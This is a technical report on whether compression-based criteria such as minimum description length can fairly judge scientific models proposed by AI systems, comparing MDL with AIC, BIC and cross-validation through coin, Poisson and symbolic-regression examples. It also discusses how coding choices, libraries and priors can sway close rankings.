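# Whether compression-based criteria can fairly judge world models proposed by AI scientists

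## What it means to score a scientific model by compression

Scoring a scientific model by compression means counting the bits needed to write down the model, plus the bits needed to write down the data using the model. The model with the smallest total scores best. The idea dates from the 1960s, and its main form in statistics is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It matters more now because AI systems propose scientific models faster than people can check them, and compression is an attractive way to sort them because a computer can calculate the score from the data alone.

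Whether it is fair to judge a model by compression depends partly on what one wants from the model. One may want the true model, which describes the process behind the data, the model that best predicts new observations, or the shortest account that still captures the pattern. Often a single model is all three. When it isn't, people who argue about compression can easily misunderstand each other because they have different aims.

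### AI scientists and world models

An AI scientist is an AI system that proposes scientific models or hypotheses, tests them on data or experiments, and revises them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term for systems that do all three, so a program that only predicts protein structures does not qualify. An early example is Adam, a robot that worked on yeast genetics. Adam represented rival hypotheses in a logical language, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis.

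A world model is an explicit model of how some part of the world behaves, which can predict observations and sometimes the effects of actions. It can be as small as one equation, such as the law of falling bodies, h = ½gt². This gives the time t an object takes to fall from a height h, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A world model can also be an enormous simulator, like the one Kolly and Segerie describe in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. AI systems would write it in a formal language, and Kolly and Segerie compare it to "a combination between Google Earth, GTA-4 and Kerbal Space Program". The simulator would have to follow the laws of chemistry in a room where a robot runs a chemistry experiment, but it could leave out microscopic detail in an ordinary room.

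Such models have become easy to propose, but checking them has not kept up. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) gives families of gravitational theories as a space that AI systems could search at scale, testing each candidate against data. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as slow and costly, and the gap between ideas and tests as widening in most disciplines. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a poll of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards work such as experiments and data collection. The pollsters recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

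Mathematics is the exception, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that coming up with ideas is the hard part where a quick and exact check exists, and verifying them is the hard part nearly everywhere else. Asking other AI systems for their opinion does not solve this problem. Celik (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, argues that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. A code length at least does not depend on anybody's opinion of the finished model, although opinion can enter at an earlier stage, as explained below.

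### Why a probability is a code length

A sender can encode a message made up of the letters a, b and c by writing a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split a string of bits back into letters without separators. The codewords are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, and raising ½ to those powers gives ½, ¼ and ¼, which add up to one.

That is no accident. For every code of this kind the sum of 2 to the power of minus the length is at most one, a result that information theorists call the Kraft inequality. Short codewords are therefore a limited budget, just as probability is: giving one outcome a shorter codeword means giving others longer ones. Each code corresponds to a probability distribution and each distribution to a code, with

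L(x) = −log₂ P(x).

A code matched to a probability distribution P encodes an outcome x in −log₂ P(x) bits. An outcome with probability ½ takes one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but the effect of rounding is negligible for long data sets. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald calls this correspondence between codes and distributions the most important observation of the tutorial. He also notes that using a code does not require believing that the data came from the matching distribution. If they did, that code is the shortest on average, and any other code adds an expected number of bits per observation equal to the KL divergence between the two codes' distributions.

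A large saving from compression is evidence of a pattern in the data. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. There are too few short descriptions for most strings to have one. Under any given code, at most one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on random tosses is below one in a million.

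The code has to exist before anyone sees the data, and much of the later trouble comes from this condition. Once the data are known, someone can always devise a code that writes the observed string as "1" and so compresses it almost to nothing.

The law of falling bodies shows how a scientific model can compress data. A table might list drop heights and fall times, with times up to ten seconds recorded to the hundredth of a second. Each time is one of about 1,000 values and takes about 10 bits to record. If the law is stated first, only the difference between each measured time and the predicted one has to be recorded. If these differences stay within three hundredths of a second either way, there are seven possible values, which take less than 3 bits. The law saves about 7 bits per row, so as rows are added, the total saving soon exceeds the bits needed to state the law.

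### A coin with 700 ones

MDL turns this into a rule. Among the candidate hypotheses H for data D, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the description of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data given the hypothesis. This is the two-part form, the simplest of several. Work on symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula and not only its coefficients, scores formulas in the same way: *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of that field, writes the code length as a complexity term plus an error term.

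Take 1,000 binary outcomes, of which 700 are ones. The first model is a fair coin. It gives each outcome probability ½, so the data cost exactly 1,000 bits, and the model has no adjustable part to describe. The second is a coin whose bias is fitted to the data, so that a one has probability 0.7. Each one now costs −log₂ 0.7, about 0.515 bits, and each zero costs −log₂ 0.3, about 1.737 bits. The data come to

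700 × 0.515 + 300 × 1.737 ≈ 881 bits.

The description for the fitted coin must also include its bias. A sample of n tosses determines the bias only to within roughly 1/√n, so further digits add bits without improving compression. That leaves about √n distinguishable values, and specifying one takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. For 1,000 tosses, this is about 32 values, or 5 bits. (The exact length includes a small constant that does not grow with the data.) The total is 886 bits, 114 fewer than the 1,000 needed with a fair coin.

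With 520 ones, the fair coin gives the shorter description instead. The fitted coin describes the data in about 999 bits, but its parameter brings the total to 1,004. The fitted coin becomes the better choice at about 542 ones. Finding this threshold doesn't require choosing a significance level, which is a large part of why people like the method.

### Where the idea came from

Ray Solomonoff (1964) and Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) independently proposed the purest version, which defines the complexity of a data set as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No procedure can find that program for every data set, so the definition serves only as an ideal. In 1968, Chris Wallace and David Boulton, unaware of Kolmogorov's idea, published a related criterion that can be used in practice, minimum message length. According to Grünwald and Roos's *Minimum Description Length Revisited*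 (2019), Jorma Rissanen was inspired by Kolmogorov and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, and named and analysed MDL in a 1978 paper.

Rissanen held the unusual view that there are only models and data, with no true distribution behind them, and that "noise" is whatever the current model fails to compress. Grünwald's view is milder. He treats recovering the truth, in the ideal case where one of the candidate models is true, as a sanity check that any decent method should pass. But he too rejects the idea that MDL assumes simple models are more likely to be true. He sees the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. A compression score therefore measures brevity directly and, because codes correspond to probabilities, also measures prediction, but any claim that it finds the true model needs a separate argument.

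### The competing scores

Compression has three main alternatives in common use. Below, L̂ is the highest likelihood a model can reach on the data by adjusting its parameters, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of observations.

AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln n

CV = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | parameters fitted without xᵢ)

Akaike's criterion (AIC) is meant to select models that predict well. A model fits the data used to estimate its parameters better than it will fit new data, and AIC's 2k term, where k is the number of fitted parameters, estimates that difference. Minimising AIC is an attempt to find the candidate model with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, whether or not the true distribution is among the candidates.

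The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is used to find the most probable model. It approximates minus twice the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the data when averaged over its prior on parameters. If one candidate is true and all are equally probable beforehand, the one with the lowest BIC is the most probable given the data. Dividing BIC by two and converting it to bits gives a penalty of ½ log₂ n per parameter, the same as in the coin example above.

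Cross-validation tests prediction directly. It fits the model to part of the data, scores it on the rest and repeats this over several splits. The formula above is for the version that leaves out one observation at a time.

These differences can determine which model scores better. The scores below again compare the fair coin with the fitted coin, now for 530 ones in 1,000 tosses, where a lower score is better.

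| Score | Fair coin | Fitted coin | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code length (bits) | 1,000.0 | 1,002.4 | Fair |
| BIC | 1,386.3 | 1,389.6 | Fair |
| AIC | 1,386.3 | 1,384.7 | Fitted |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation (bits) | 1,000.0 | 998.8 | Fitted |

None of the four is wrong. The fitted bias shortens the data by 2.6 bits, which suggests slightly better forecasts but is less than the 5 bits needed to encode the parameter. Someone betting on the next toss and someone trying to find out whether the coin is fair could reasonably use different rows.

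### Burfoot's claim

*Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision* (Burfoot, 2010) proposes using compression to settle disputes between scientific theories in general. A field agrees on one very large database, and each theory is turned into a program that compresses it. A theory's score is the length of the compressed file plus the length of the program, and lower scores are better.

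Burfoot argues through invented stories about a physicist called Sophie. In one, a self-styled shaman challenges her to predict how long a ball will stay in the air. Sophie says 2 seconds, the shaman says between 1 and 30, and the timer reads 2.134, so the shaman claims victory. Sophie replies that a theory should assign probabilities. If her forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, as Burfoot suggests, and the shaman's is uniform over the interval, then her Newtonian forecast encodes the result of this launch in about 5 fewer bits than the shaman's. The gap keeps growing over many launches.

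In a later story, Sophie's theory compresses a database of 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. A rival theory with tens of thousands of extra parameters compresses it to 2.1 billion, which impresses her colleagues until she notices that the rival's program is 6.7 billion bits long. With the program included, the rival's total is 8.8 billion bits, so Sophie's theory wins.

Scoring by compression is appealing because it promises a judgment that nobody can influence. Burfoot (2011) argues in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* that a field makes progress when it validates results by a mechanical procedure, free from individual bias and group pressure. Program length depends on the programming language, but Burfoot replies that a field can fix the language in advance, and that in any case a theory written in an unusual language can include a simulator for that language, whose length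 is negligible compared with a vast database.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because ranking two theories depends on the difference between their scores, and it is this difference that must be large compared with the simulator. If two theories each need about 3 billion bits and differ by ten thousand, a simulator of a million bits is tiny next to either total but could still reverse the order. The claim is most convincing when one theory is far ahead, but that is also when scientists least need a score to choose between them.

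Another limitation is that the method replaces controlled experiments with a stored database, and a database of passive observations may not be enough to answer a causal question. If two quantities, A and B, are linearly related with normally distributed noise, "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit the data equally well with the same number of parameters, and so compress it equally. But only the first implies that intervening on A would change B.

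### What would depend on the score

The most immediate use is deciding which machine-made hypotheses get laboratory time. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would put much more weight on explicit world models. In the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by the researcher known as davidad, AI systems would write the formal simulator described above, humans would verify it line by line, and a second AI would have to be proved safe inside it before anyone used that AI in the world. Kolly and Segerie explain that the plan would keep a collection of competing models rather than pick a single best one, and would judge actions by the worst case among them, partly so that nobody has to put a probability on every theory. In a 2024 note on the original post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad calls that draft largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded AI.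 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit allowance for uncertainty. The first plan has to decide which models get into the collection, and the second has to decide how much each theory counts. A bias towards the wrong kind of brevity could do harm in either decision, even though neither plan simply chooses the shortest description.

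### Five tests of fairness

A score might be fair in some senses but not others. The evidence in the rest of the report relates to five tests of fairness.

1. The score finds the truth when the truth is on the list. Statisticians call this consistency: as data accumulate, the probability of selecting the right model approaches one. In practice it also matters how much data that takes.

2. The score finds the best approximation when the truth is not on the list. Statisticians call a setting M-open when none of the candidates is true and the list may still grow. King, who suggests message length for finding compact explanations and a separate method for prediction, considers scientific discovery generally M-open. Grünwald gives a benign case, in which the data follow an exponential curve and the candidates are all polynomials. MDL picks higher degrees as the sample grows and closes in on the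 curve. Less benign cases exist.

3. The verdict does not turn on arbitrary coding choices. An equation can be short in one notation and long in another. If two competent people can make reasonable choices of code and get opposite rankings, the ranking is telling us about the codes.

4. The score treats noisy and precise fields alike. A coin that shows ones exactly 70% of the time earns back the cost of its parameter after about 18 tosses, while at 52% it takes about 5,400. That much is just the price of weak evidence. The danger lies in comparing raw compression across fields. The fitted coin with 700 ones still needs 886 of the original 1,000 bits, and it would need nearly as many if it were exactly right. By that measure a perfect theory of something noisy, like human choice, could look worse than a mediocre theory of planetary orbits.

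5. The score withstands a proposer that searches hard for a good score. Some AI systems already work this way. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, generates many candidates, keeps those that score highest and breeds the next generation from them. Try a million models on random data and a lucky saving of 20 bits is no longer surprising. An honest code has a defence, since picking out one model from a million itself costs about 20 bits and cancels the luck. The defence fails if the proposer can choose the code after seeing the data, or can hide part of the model where nobody counts it, as Sophie's rival did.

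## How a code length is calculated and where judgement enters

Each code corresponds to a single probability distribution, but most scientific models are families of distributions. "A coin with an unknown bias" covers every bias from 0 to 1, and "a straight line plus noise" covers every slope. To calculate a code length for such a model, someone first has to choose one distribution to represent the whole family.

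*Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006) explains why the code cannot be based on the member of the model family that fits the data best. The receiver needs the code before the data arrive, and nobody knows the best-fitting parameters until afterwards. Any usable code therefore takes more bits than the best fit in hindsight on at least some data sets. Statisticians call the excess the regret. For the coin with 700 ones in 1,000 tosses, the best fit took 881.3 bits and the two-part code 886.3, so the regret was 5 bits.

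Four codes are in common use. Grünwald and Roos show that for well-behaved models they all come to roughly

−log₂ p(x | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n + C,

where x is the data, θ̂ the best-fitting parameter values, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations. The four differ in C, which does not grow with the data. On the 700-ones coin they agree to within a bit: 886.3 for the two-part code, 886.1 for a Bayesian code with a flat prior, and 886.6 for both normalised maximum likelihood and a prequential code. With more parameters, fewer data or a close race, C can decide the result, and C is where most of the judgement enters.

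### Two-part codes

A two-part code states a parameter value and then the data given that value. Its length is the minimum, over a grid of allowed values θ, of

−log₂ w(θ) − log₂ p(x | θ).

The user supplies the grid and a probability w for each point on it. The coin example used about 32 evenly spaced values. Someone studying a rare disease might instead put most of the points near zero, so that small rates take fewer bits to state than large ones.

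The same method can encode a model's structure. Suppose a regression may use any of 20 variables. Grünwald and Roos first encode how many it uses, with 21 possibilities, and then which ones. There are 1,140 ways to choose three variables, so naming three takes log₂ 21 + log₂ 1,140, or about 14.5 bits. This code favours models with few variables, in the hope that even a few will predict reasonably well.

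Two-part codes are slightly wasteful. The sender could describe the same data using any point on the grid but only uses the best one, so some codewords never occur. Choosing a good grid is also complicated for models with many continuous parameters.

### Bayesian codes

The Bayesian code avoids the grid by averaging over all parameter values:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ.

This is the marginal likelihood, and −log₂ p(x) is the code length. The user supplies the prior w.

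The choice of prior can change the code length substantially. If a slope has a flat prior between −10 and 10, and the data locate it well inside that range, widening the prior to run from −100 to 100 adds log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, although neither the data nor the fit has changed. The added length grows without limit as the prior widens, so a flat prior over all real numbers gives no code. The usual solution is to set aside the first few observations, use them to turn the flat prior into a proper one, and score only the rest. Every model in the comparison has to set aside the same observations.

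Because the code averages over the members of a family, its length scores the family rather than any one member. Vitányi and Li give an example in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes 1/3 twice as probable as 2/3. The best single hypothesis is 1/3, but the best forecast for the next toss is the probability-weighted average, 4/9.

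### Normalised maximum likelihood

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) starts from the best fit that the receiver could not have known, and scales it down until it becomes a proper distribution:

p(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ p(y | θ̂(y)).

The sum adds the probabilities that every possible data set y gets from its own best-fitting parameters. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes. The best fit to 00 or 11 is a coin that always lands the same way, which gives the observed outcome probability 1. The best fit to 01 or 10 is a fair coin, which gives it probability ¼. The sum is 2.5, so the NML probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The logarithm of the sum, here 1.3 bits, is the model's parametric complexity. A family that can fit almost any data set closely has a large sum and so a high complexity. For ten tosses, Myung and colleagues get a sum of 4.66, or 2.2 bits.

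NML has the same regret on every data set, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. It requires neither a prior nor the assumption that the model is true. It is therefore the closest to a code without judgement, but the user still has to specify which data sets were possible, including the number of observations. Planning three tosses instead of two lowers the probability that NML assigns to starting with 00 from 0.400 to 0.397.

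The more serious problem is that the sum is often infinite. De Rooij and Grünwald study two simple models of counts in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*. The Poisson model suits counts of independent events, such as calls arriving in an hour. In the geometric model, the probability falls by a constant factor each time the count rises by one. Both models have one parameter, the mean, and infinite complexity because the mean can be arbitrarily large.

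If the mean may not exceed some cap M, both complexities become finite. For large samples, apart from a term that the two models share, they are

Poisson: log₂(2√M)

geometric: log₂(2 ln(√M + √(M + 1))).

The Poisson model is 0.8 bits more complex than the geometric model with a cap of 10, 1.7 bits with a cap of 100 and 2.9 bits with a cap of 1,000. AIC and BIC don't account for this difference. Each model has one parameter, so both receive the same penalty and the one that fits better is selected. When de Rooij and Grünwald simulated data with a mean of 4, selecting the better fit misclassified geometric samples as Poisson about four times as often as the reverse. With a mean of 16, it did so about twenty times as often.

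The cap corrects for this, but someone has to choose it, and they can handicap the Poisson model as much as they like by raising it. A cap of 1,000 overcorrected in the simulations. Encoding the range of the mean first, as in a two-part code, worked reasonably well. The most dependable method was a Bayesian code that used the first observation to make its prior proper. Grünwald and Roos describe a more general device, the luckiness function, which multiplies the likelihood before normalisation and so gives some parameter values shorter codes. It resembles a prior but need not express a belief. The user chooses the kinds of data on which the method will do well with a small sample, and accepts slower progress on others.

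### Prequential codes and cross-validation

A prequential code predicts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the losses:

L = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | parameters fitted to x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here the user supplies a rule for fitting the parameters, a way to start, and an order for the data. For a coin, a good rule is to predict a one with probability (ones so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). The first prediction is ½, and it rises to ¾ if the first toss is a one. The plain fraction of ones would instead rule out a zero at that point, and the first zero to appear would make the code infinitely long.

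With this rule for the coin, the order of the tosses doesn't affect the total, but in general the order of the data does. Daily temperatures come in a natural order, but someone has to choose the order for patients in a survey.

Sensible fitting rules can also distort a comparison. When de Rooij and Grünwald predicted each count using the average of the earlier ones, the error went the opposite way from BIC's. With samples of 30, they misclassified Poisson data as geometric about seven times as often as the reverse, and the bias grew with sample size. They traced this to the code's regret, which is the usual ½ log₂ n multiplied by the variance of the data and divided by the variance the model expects. With a mean of 4, a Poisson distribution has variance 4 and a geometric one has variance 20. A Poisson model therefore has five times the usual regret on geometric data, and a geometric model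 has a fifth of it on Poisson data, so the geometric model is favoured in both cases.

Prequential coding resembles cross-validation, because both score a model only on observations that played no part in fitting it. But leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each toss in a sample of 1,000 from the other 999. A prequential code predicts the tenth toss from nine. (The cross-validation total is also not a code length, since no receiver could decode an observation using later ones.)

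For the coin that gave 530 ones, for example, the fitted model scored slightly better than the fair one in cross-validation. Under the prequential code it does worse, taking 1,002.7 bits to the fair model's 1,000. The best fit in hindsight takes 997.4 bits, and the other 5.3 are needed to learn the bias along the way. Roughly half of those 5.3 bits come from the first 30 or so tosses.

Whether those early mistakes should count depends on the purpose. They are irrelevant to someone who will use the model from now on, fitted to all the data, and cross-validation is a more direct test of how well that model will predict. But they are part of the evidence on whether the data support an extra parameter at all. A flexible model that learns slowly can end up as the better predictor and still have the worse prequential total.

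### The price of a formula

So far the models have been given, and only their parameters needed encoding. When a machine searches for the formula itself, the formula also needs a code length. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generate every formula up to a certain size from a chosen set of operators, fit each one to data and rank them all by description length. They measure size by drawing the formula as a tree, in which each operator, variable or parameter is a node. In bits, their score is

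L = −log₂ L̂ + s log₂ m + Σ log₂ cⱼ + Σ [1 + log₂(|θ̂ᵢ| / Δᵢ)].

The first term, in which L̂ is the maximised likelihood, encodes the residuals (the differences between the data and the formula's predictions). The second encodes a tree of s nodes that uses m distinct symbols. The third encodes whole-number constants c, such as the 3 in a cube. The last encodes the fitted parameters, with one bit for each parameter's sign and the rest for its size in steps of Δ.

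The step size comes from a trade-off. Rounding a parameter to steps of Δ gives an average squared error of Δ²/12, which lengthens the residual term in proportion to the Fisher information I, a measure of how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. Larger steps lengthen the residuals, and smaller ones lengthen the parameter. The total is shortest at Δ = √(12/I), so the data themselves determine how many digits are worth recording. (At that step size, rounding adds about 0.7 bits per parameter on average, which the published score leaves out.)

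One of their tests uses 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate at different times. The variable x is one plus the redshift, which increases further back in time, and the formulas give the square of the expansion rate. The table compares the top-ranked formula with the one from standard cosmology, which ranked 39th.

| Part of the description (bits, rounded) | θ₀x² | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |
|---|---|---|
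| Residuals | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Operators and constants | 7.9 | 18.0 |
| Parameters | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Total | 23.6 | 33.9 |

The standard formula fits slightly better but ranks lower because its expression takes more bits to encode. The winning formula, θ₀·x·x, has five nodes and three distinct symbols, so it takes 5 log₂ 3 = 7.9 bits. The standard formula, with its cube written x·x·x, has nine nodes and four distinct symbols, so it takes 9 log₂ 4 = 18 bits. The winner's single parameter adds few bits because the 32 measurements determine θ₀ = 3,883 only to within about 5%. The value is encoded in steps about 620 wide, which puts it about 6.3 steps from zero, and log₂ 6.3 plus the sign bit is 3.7 bits.

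AIC and BIC have no term for operators, so two formulas with the same number of parameters get the same penalty however elaborate one of them is. Bartlett and colleagues consider this a decisive reason not to use either criterion to judge formulas. The two criteria also disagree on these figures, with the standard formula scoring slightly better on AIC and the simpler one scoring better on BIC.

Several choices are built into the score. It treats all operators as equally likely, although addition is much more common than a logarithm. It also leaves out the bits needed to specify which symbols a formula uses, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. That omission hardly matters here, because picking three of the eight available symbols would take 5.8 bits and picking four would take 6.1. The choice of zero point matters more. Recording a temperature to a given precision takes nearly 4 bits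 more as 293 kelvin than as 20 degrees Celsius, because 293 is more steps from zero. If only one of two rival formulas contains that parameter, switching between kelvin and Celsius could reverse a close ranking.

The choice of operators also affects the code length. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, uses the tangent as an example. If the operator set includes tan, then tan(x) has two nodes and two symbols and takes 2 bits. If not, it is written as sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four symbols and takes 10 bits.

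### The choice of language

Operators are a small case of the choice of a description language. Vitányi and Li study the idealised version of MDL, which measures both parts of the description by Kolmogorov's shortest programs. The choice of programming language affects those lengths, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

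|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C,

where K is the length of the shortest program in each language. The proof rests on the same simulator as Burfoot's reply about unusual languages, since its length is the same whatever the program does.

Vitányi and Li call the resulting measure objective, but only asymptotically. The theorem puts no limit on the size of C, so, as with Burfoot's reply, a change of language can still reverse a close ranking. If C is a million bits, the gap between two models can move by two million bits. The fitted coin with 70% ones saves about 0.12 bits per toss compared with a fair one, so the theorem would then guarantee a language-independent verdict only after about 17 million tosses. Sensible languages will usually differ by much less than the worst case on ordinary formulas, but that is a fact about the languages people happen to use and doesn't follow from the theorem.

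When an AI system writes its model as computer code, the language includes every library that the code can call. For example, suppose that adding a seasonal term to a model of hospital admissions shortens the encoded data by 30 bits. If the library already contains a seasonal function, calling it takes 10 bits, so the total code length falls by 20 bits. If the program has to define the function itself, the term takes 60 bits, so the total rises by 30 bits for the same data.

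Either accounting is defensible. If 50 of the 60 bits define the function and 10 call it, a field that often needs seasonal terms can define it once and spread those 50 bits across its data sets. Over two similar data sets, the term still lengthens the total code by 10 bits, but over three it shortens it by 10. A standard library is a record of what has been useful before, so it seems reasonable to let new models use it.

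But the argument applies only to what was in the library before the data arrived. If an AI system can add its own helper functions and then call them for 10 bits each, it can move most of a model into those functions, where its length isn't counted. A library that includes a large pretrained network is harder to judge, because the network may have been trained on the data that the model is supposed to explain. At a minimum, a fair comparison needs a dated list of what the code length excludes, and must count the full length of everything added later.

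### Neural networks

Almost any neural network would score very badly if its code length included every parameter written out, since a billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using the network's current predictions, both sides train on it, and they repeat this for each remaining example. At the end the receiver has the data and the same trained network as the sender, although the sender has transmitted no weights.

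The total code length covers both the data and the network. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues add up how much worse each prediction made during training was than the finished network's would have been. On a graph of the training loss, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for simple data, because the loss falls immediately. It is large for data with a lot of learnable structure.

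Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this prequential estimate is a heuristic. They also use a more rigorous method, requential coding, in which a student network learns from artificial examples generated by a teacher network, and the code length depends on how far apart the two networks' predictions are. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly, which is enough for their purpose. That agreement is less reassuring for comparing a neural simulator with an equation, since the simulator's code length could change severalfold with the coding method.

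Both methods count the network's design and training procedure as a small fixed number of bits, so the question about libraries applies here too. The order of the data also affects the result. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final board position. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict, but with enough compute the networks also extracted more structure from them.

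### Short models that take too long to run

A short description may be useless if using it takes too much computation. The laws governing the molecules in a room fit on a page, but no computer could use them to forecast the room's air currents molecule by molecule. Ordinary description length does not count running time, so by that measure the laws would still be the better description.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Among programs that can calculate the probability of any data set within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

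program length + expected length of the data given the program.

The length of the chosen program is called the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited computing can use. The rest of the code length is called the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string, shows how much the limit on computing time matters. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. With unlimited computing, one could try every seed, so the output contains only about 128 bits of information beyond the generator's program. If the generator is secure, no method that runs in a reasonable time can predict the output much better than guessing, so the time-bounded description is close to a million bits long.

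The limit on computing can also favour a longer model. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells and produce stable shapes that move across it. Someone with enough computing power can apply the rules step by step, but others do better with a longer model that lists the shapes and how they behave. Favouring the longer model seems right when a world model has to answer questions on a deadline.

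Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, and describe it as the counterpart of using description length to choose models. Applying its time limit to rival scientific models is a natural extension, but it adds another choice, the value of the limit T. Raising T can shorten the best total code length but never lengthen it, and may shorten it more for one model than for another. A faster computer, by allowing a larger T, could therefore reverse a ranking without any new data.

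### Fixing the code in advance

Defenders of compression can answer much of this well by pointing out that every code is equivalent to a prior, so choosing a code is no worse than openly choosing a prior, as Bayesians do. Vitányi and Li describe MDL as replacing an unknown prior with one fixed by the coding scheme. Desmond shows that the score for formulas is in effect a Bayesian score whose prior favours small trees. A field can fix such a prior in advance, as Burfoot would fix the language.

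Publishing the set of operators in advance stops people from tailoring the code to the result, but it doesn't make the code neutral. Two groups could each publish a reasonable set, one with the tangent and one without, and rank the same formulas differently.

A more ambitious reply is to learn the prior from formulas that scientists already accept. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, count how often each operator appears in a collection of published formulas and give rarer operators longer codes. They concede that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but argue that it is at least explicit. Desmond's version also learns which operators tend to appear together. The default score gives sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) the same length, although physicists often add sines and hardly ever nest them. A prior that learns such combinations from physics formulas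 can give the first a shorter code.

Desmond's work on cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe, shows how much such a prior can change the result. The task was to find the formula for the energy of the field that drove the expansion, using data that amounted to three numbers. Under the default score, the top-ranked formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. Desmond thought it unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particle physics. With a prior learned from a catalogue of published inflation theories, the top-ranked formula was θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) under one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) under another. These look more like physics, but the result depended heavily on the catalogue and the choice of operators.

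More data would reduce the prior's influence. If a new kind of formula is a thousand times rarer in the collection than its rival, its code length starts about 10 bits longer. If it saves 0.1 bits per observation, it makes up the difference after 100 observations. Noise reduces the saving, so more observations are needed. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that for any fixed amount of data, there is a noise level above which the formula with the highest prior probability will score better than the true one, and that no other method could reliably find the true formula there either.

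A learned prior therefore does least harm when data are plentiful and precise. When data are scarce, it favours formulas that resemble the accepted ones, which suits routine work but hinders a discovery that needs a new kind of formula. A partial safeguard is to repeat the ranking with other codes that the field would also have accepted, and to distrust any lead smaller than the resulting change in scores. The seasonal term would fail that test, since its score changes by 50 bits and its lead was only 20.

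## Theorems for the case where the true model is among the candidates

If the true model is among the candidates, a difference of 20 or 50 bits between two reasonable codes stops mattering once there are enough data. For example, if the true coin shows ones 60% of the time and the only other candidate is a fair coin, the fair-coin model needs 0.029 more bits per toss on average, so about 1,700 tosses are enough to offset a 50-bit disadvantage for the true model.

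### Finite lists

The same argument works for any finite list of fully specified distributions for independent observations. Encoding the data with a wrong candidate takes extra bits in proportion to the sample size, while the number of bits needed to state each candidate stays the same. Grünwald concludes that, with probability one, MDL selects the true distribution for all sufficiently large samples. He adds that this depends on encoding the data in −log₂ P bits. If someone encodes the data under hypothesis H with a code that matches another distribution, H′, the method can select H when H′ is true.

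Most scientific models have parameters to fit, and such a model can be larger than necessary without adding a fixed number of bits per observation. For example, if a coin is fair, the family of coins with an unknown bias also contains the truth, and its only disadvantage is the extra bits needed to learn the bias. Under the prequential code, this takes 5.3 bits for 1,000 tosses. The criterion wrongly selects the family if the fitted coin improves the fit by more than that, which occurs in about 0.7% of samples. For a million tosses, learning the bias takes 10.3 bits, and the error rate falls to about 0.02%.

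In this setting, consistency means selecting the smallest model that contains the truth. Grünwald and Roos report that all the standard codes are consistent in this sense for finite lists of candidate models, under broad conditions. The explicit proofs cover independent data and exponential families, a large class that includes the coin-flip, Poisson and normal models.

### Infinite lists and the fair coin

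An AI scientist that can always write one more formula has an infinite list of candidate hypotheses. According to Grünwald, two-part codes are still consistent for many infinite lists, as long as the user keeps the same code for the hypotheses at every sample size. If the true hypothesis has a finite code length, the method selects it from some sample size onwards. That sample size can be very large and depends on the hypothesis and the code.

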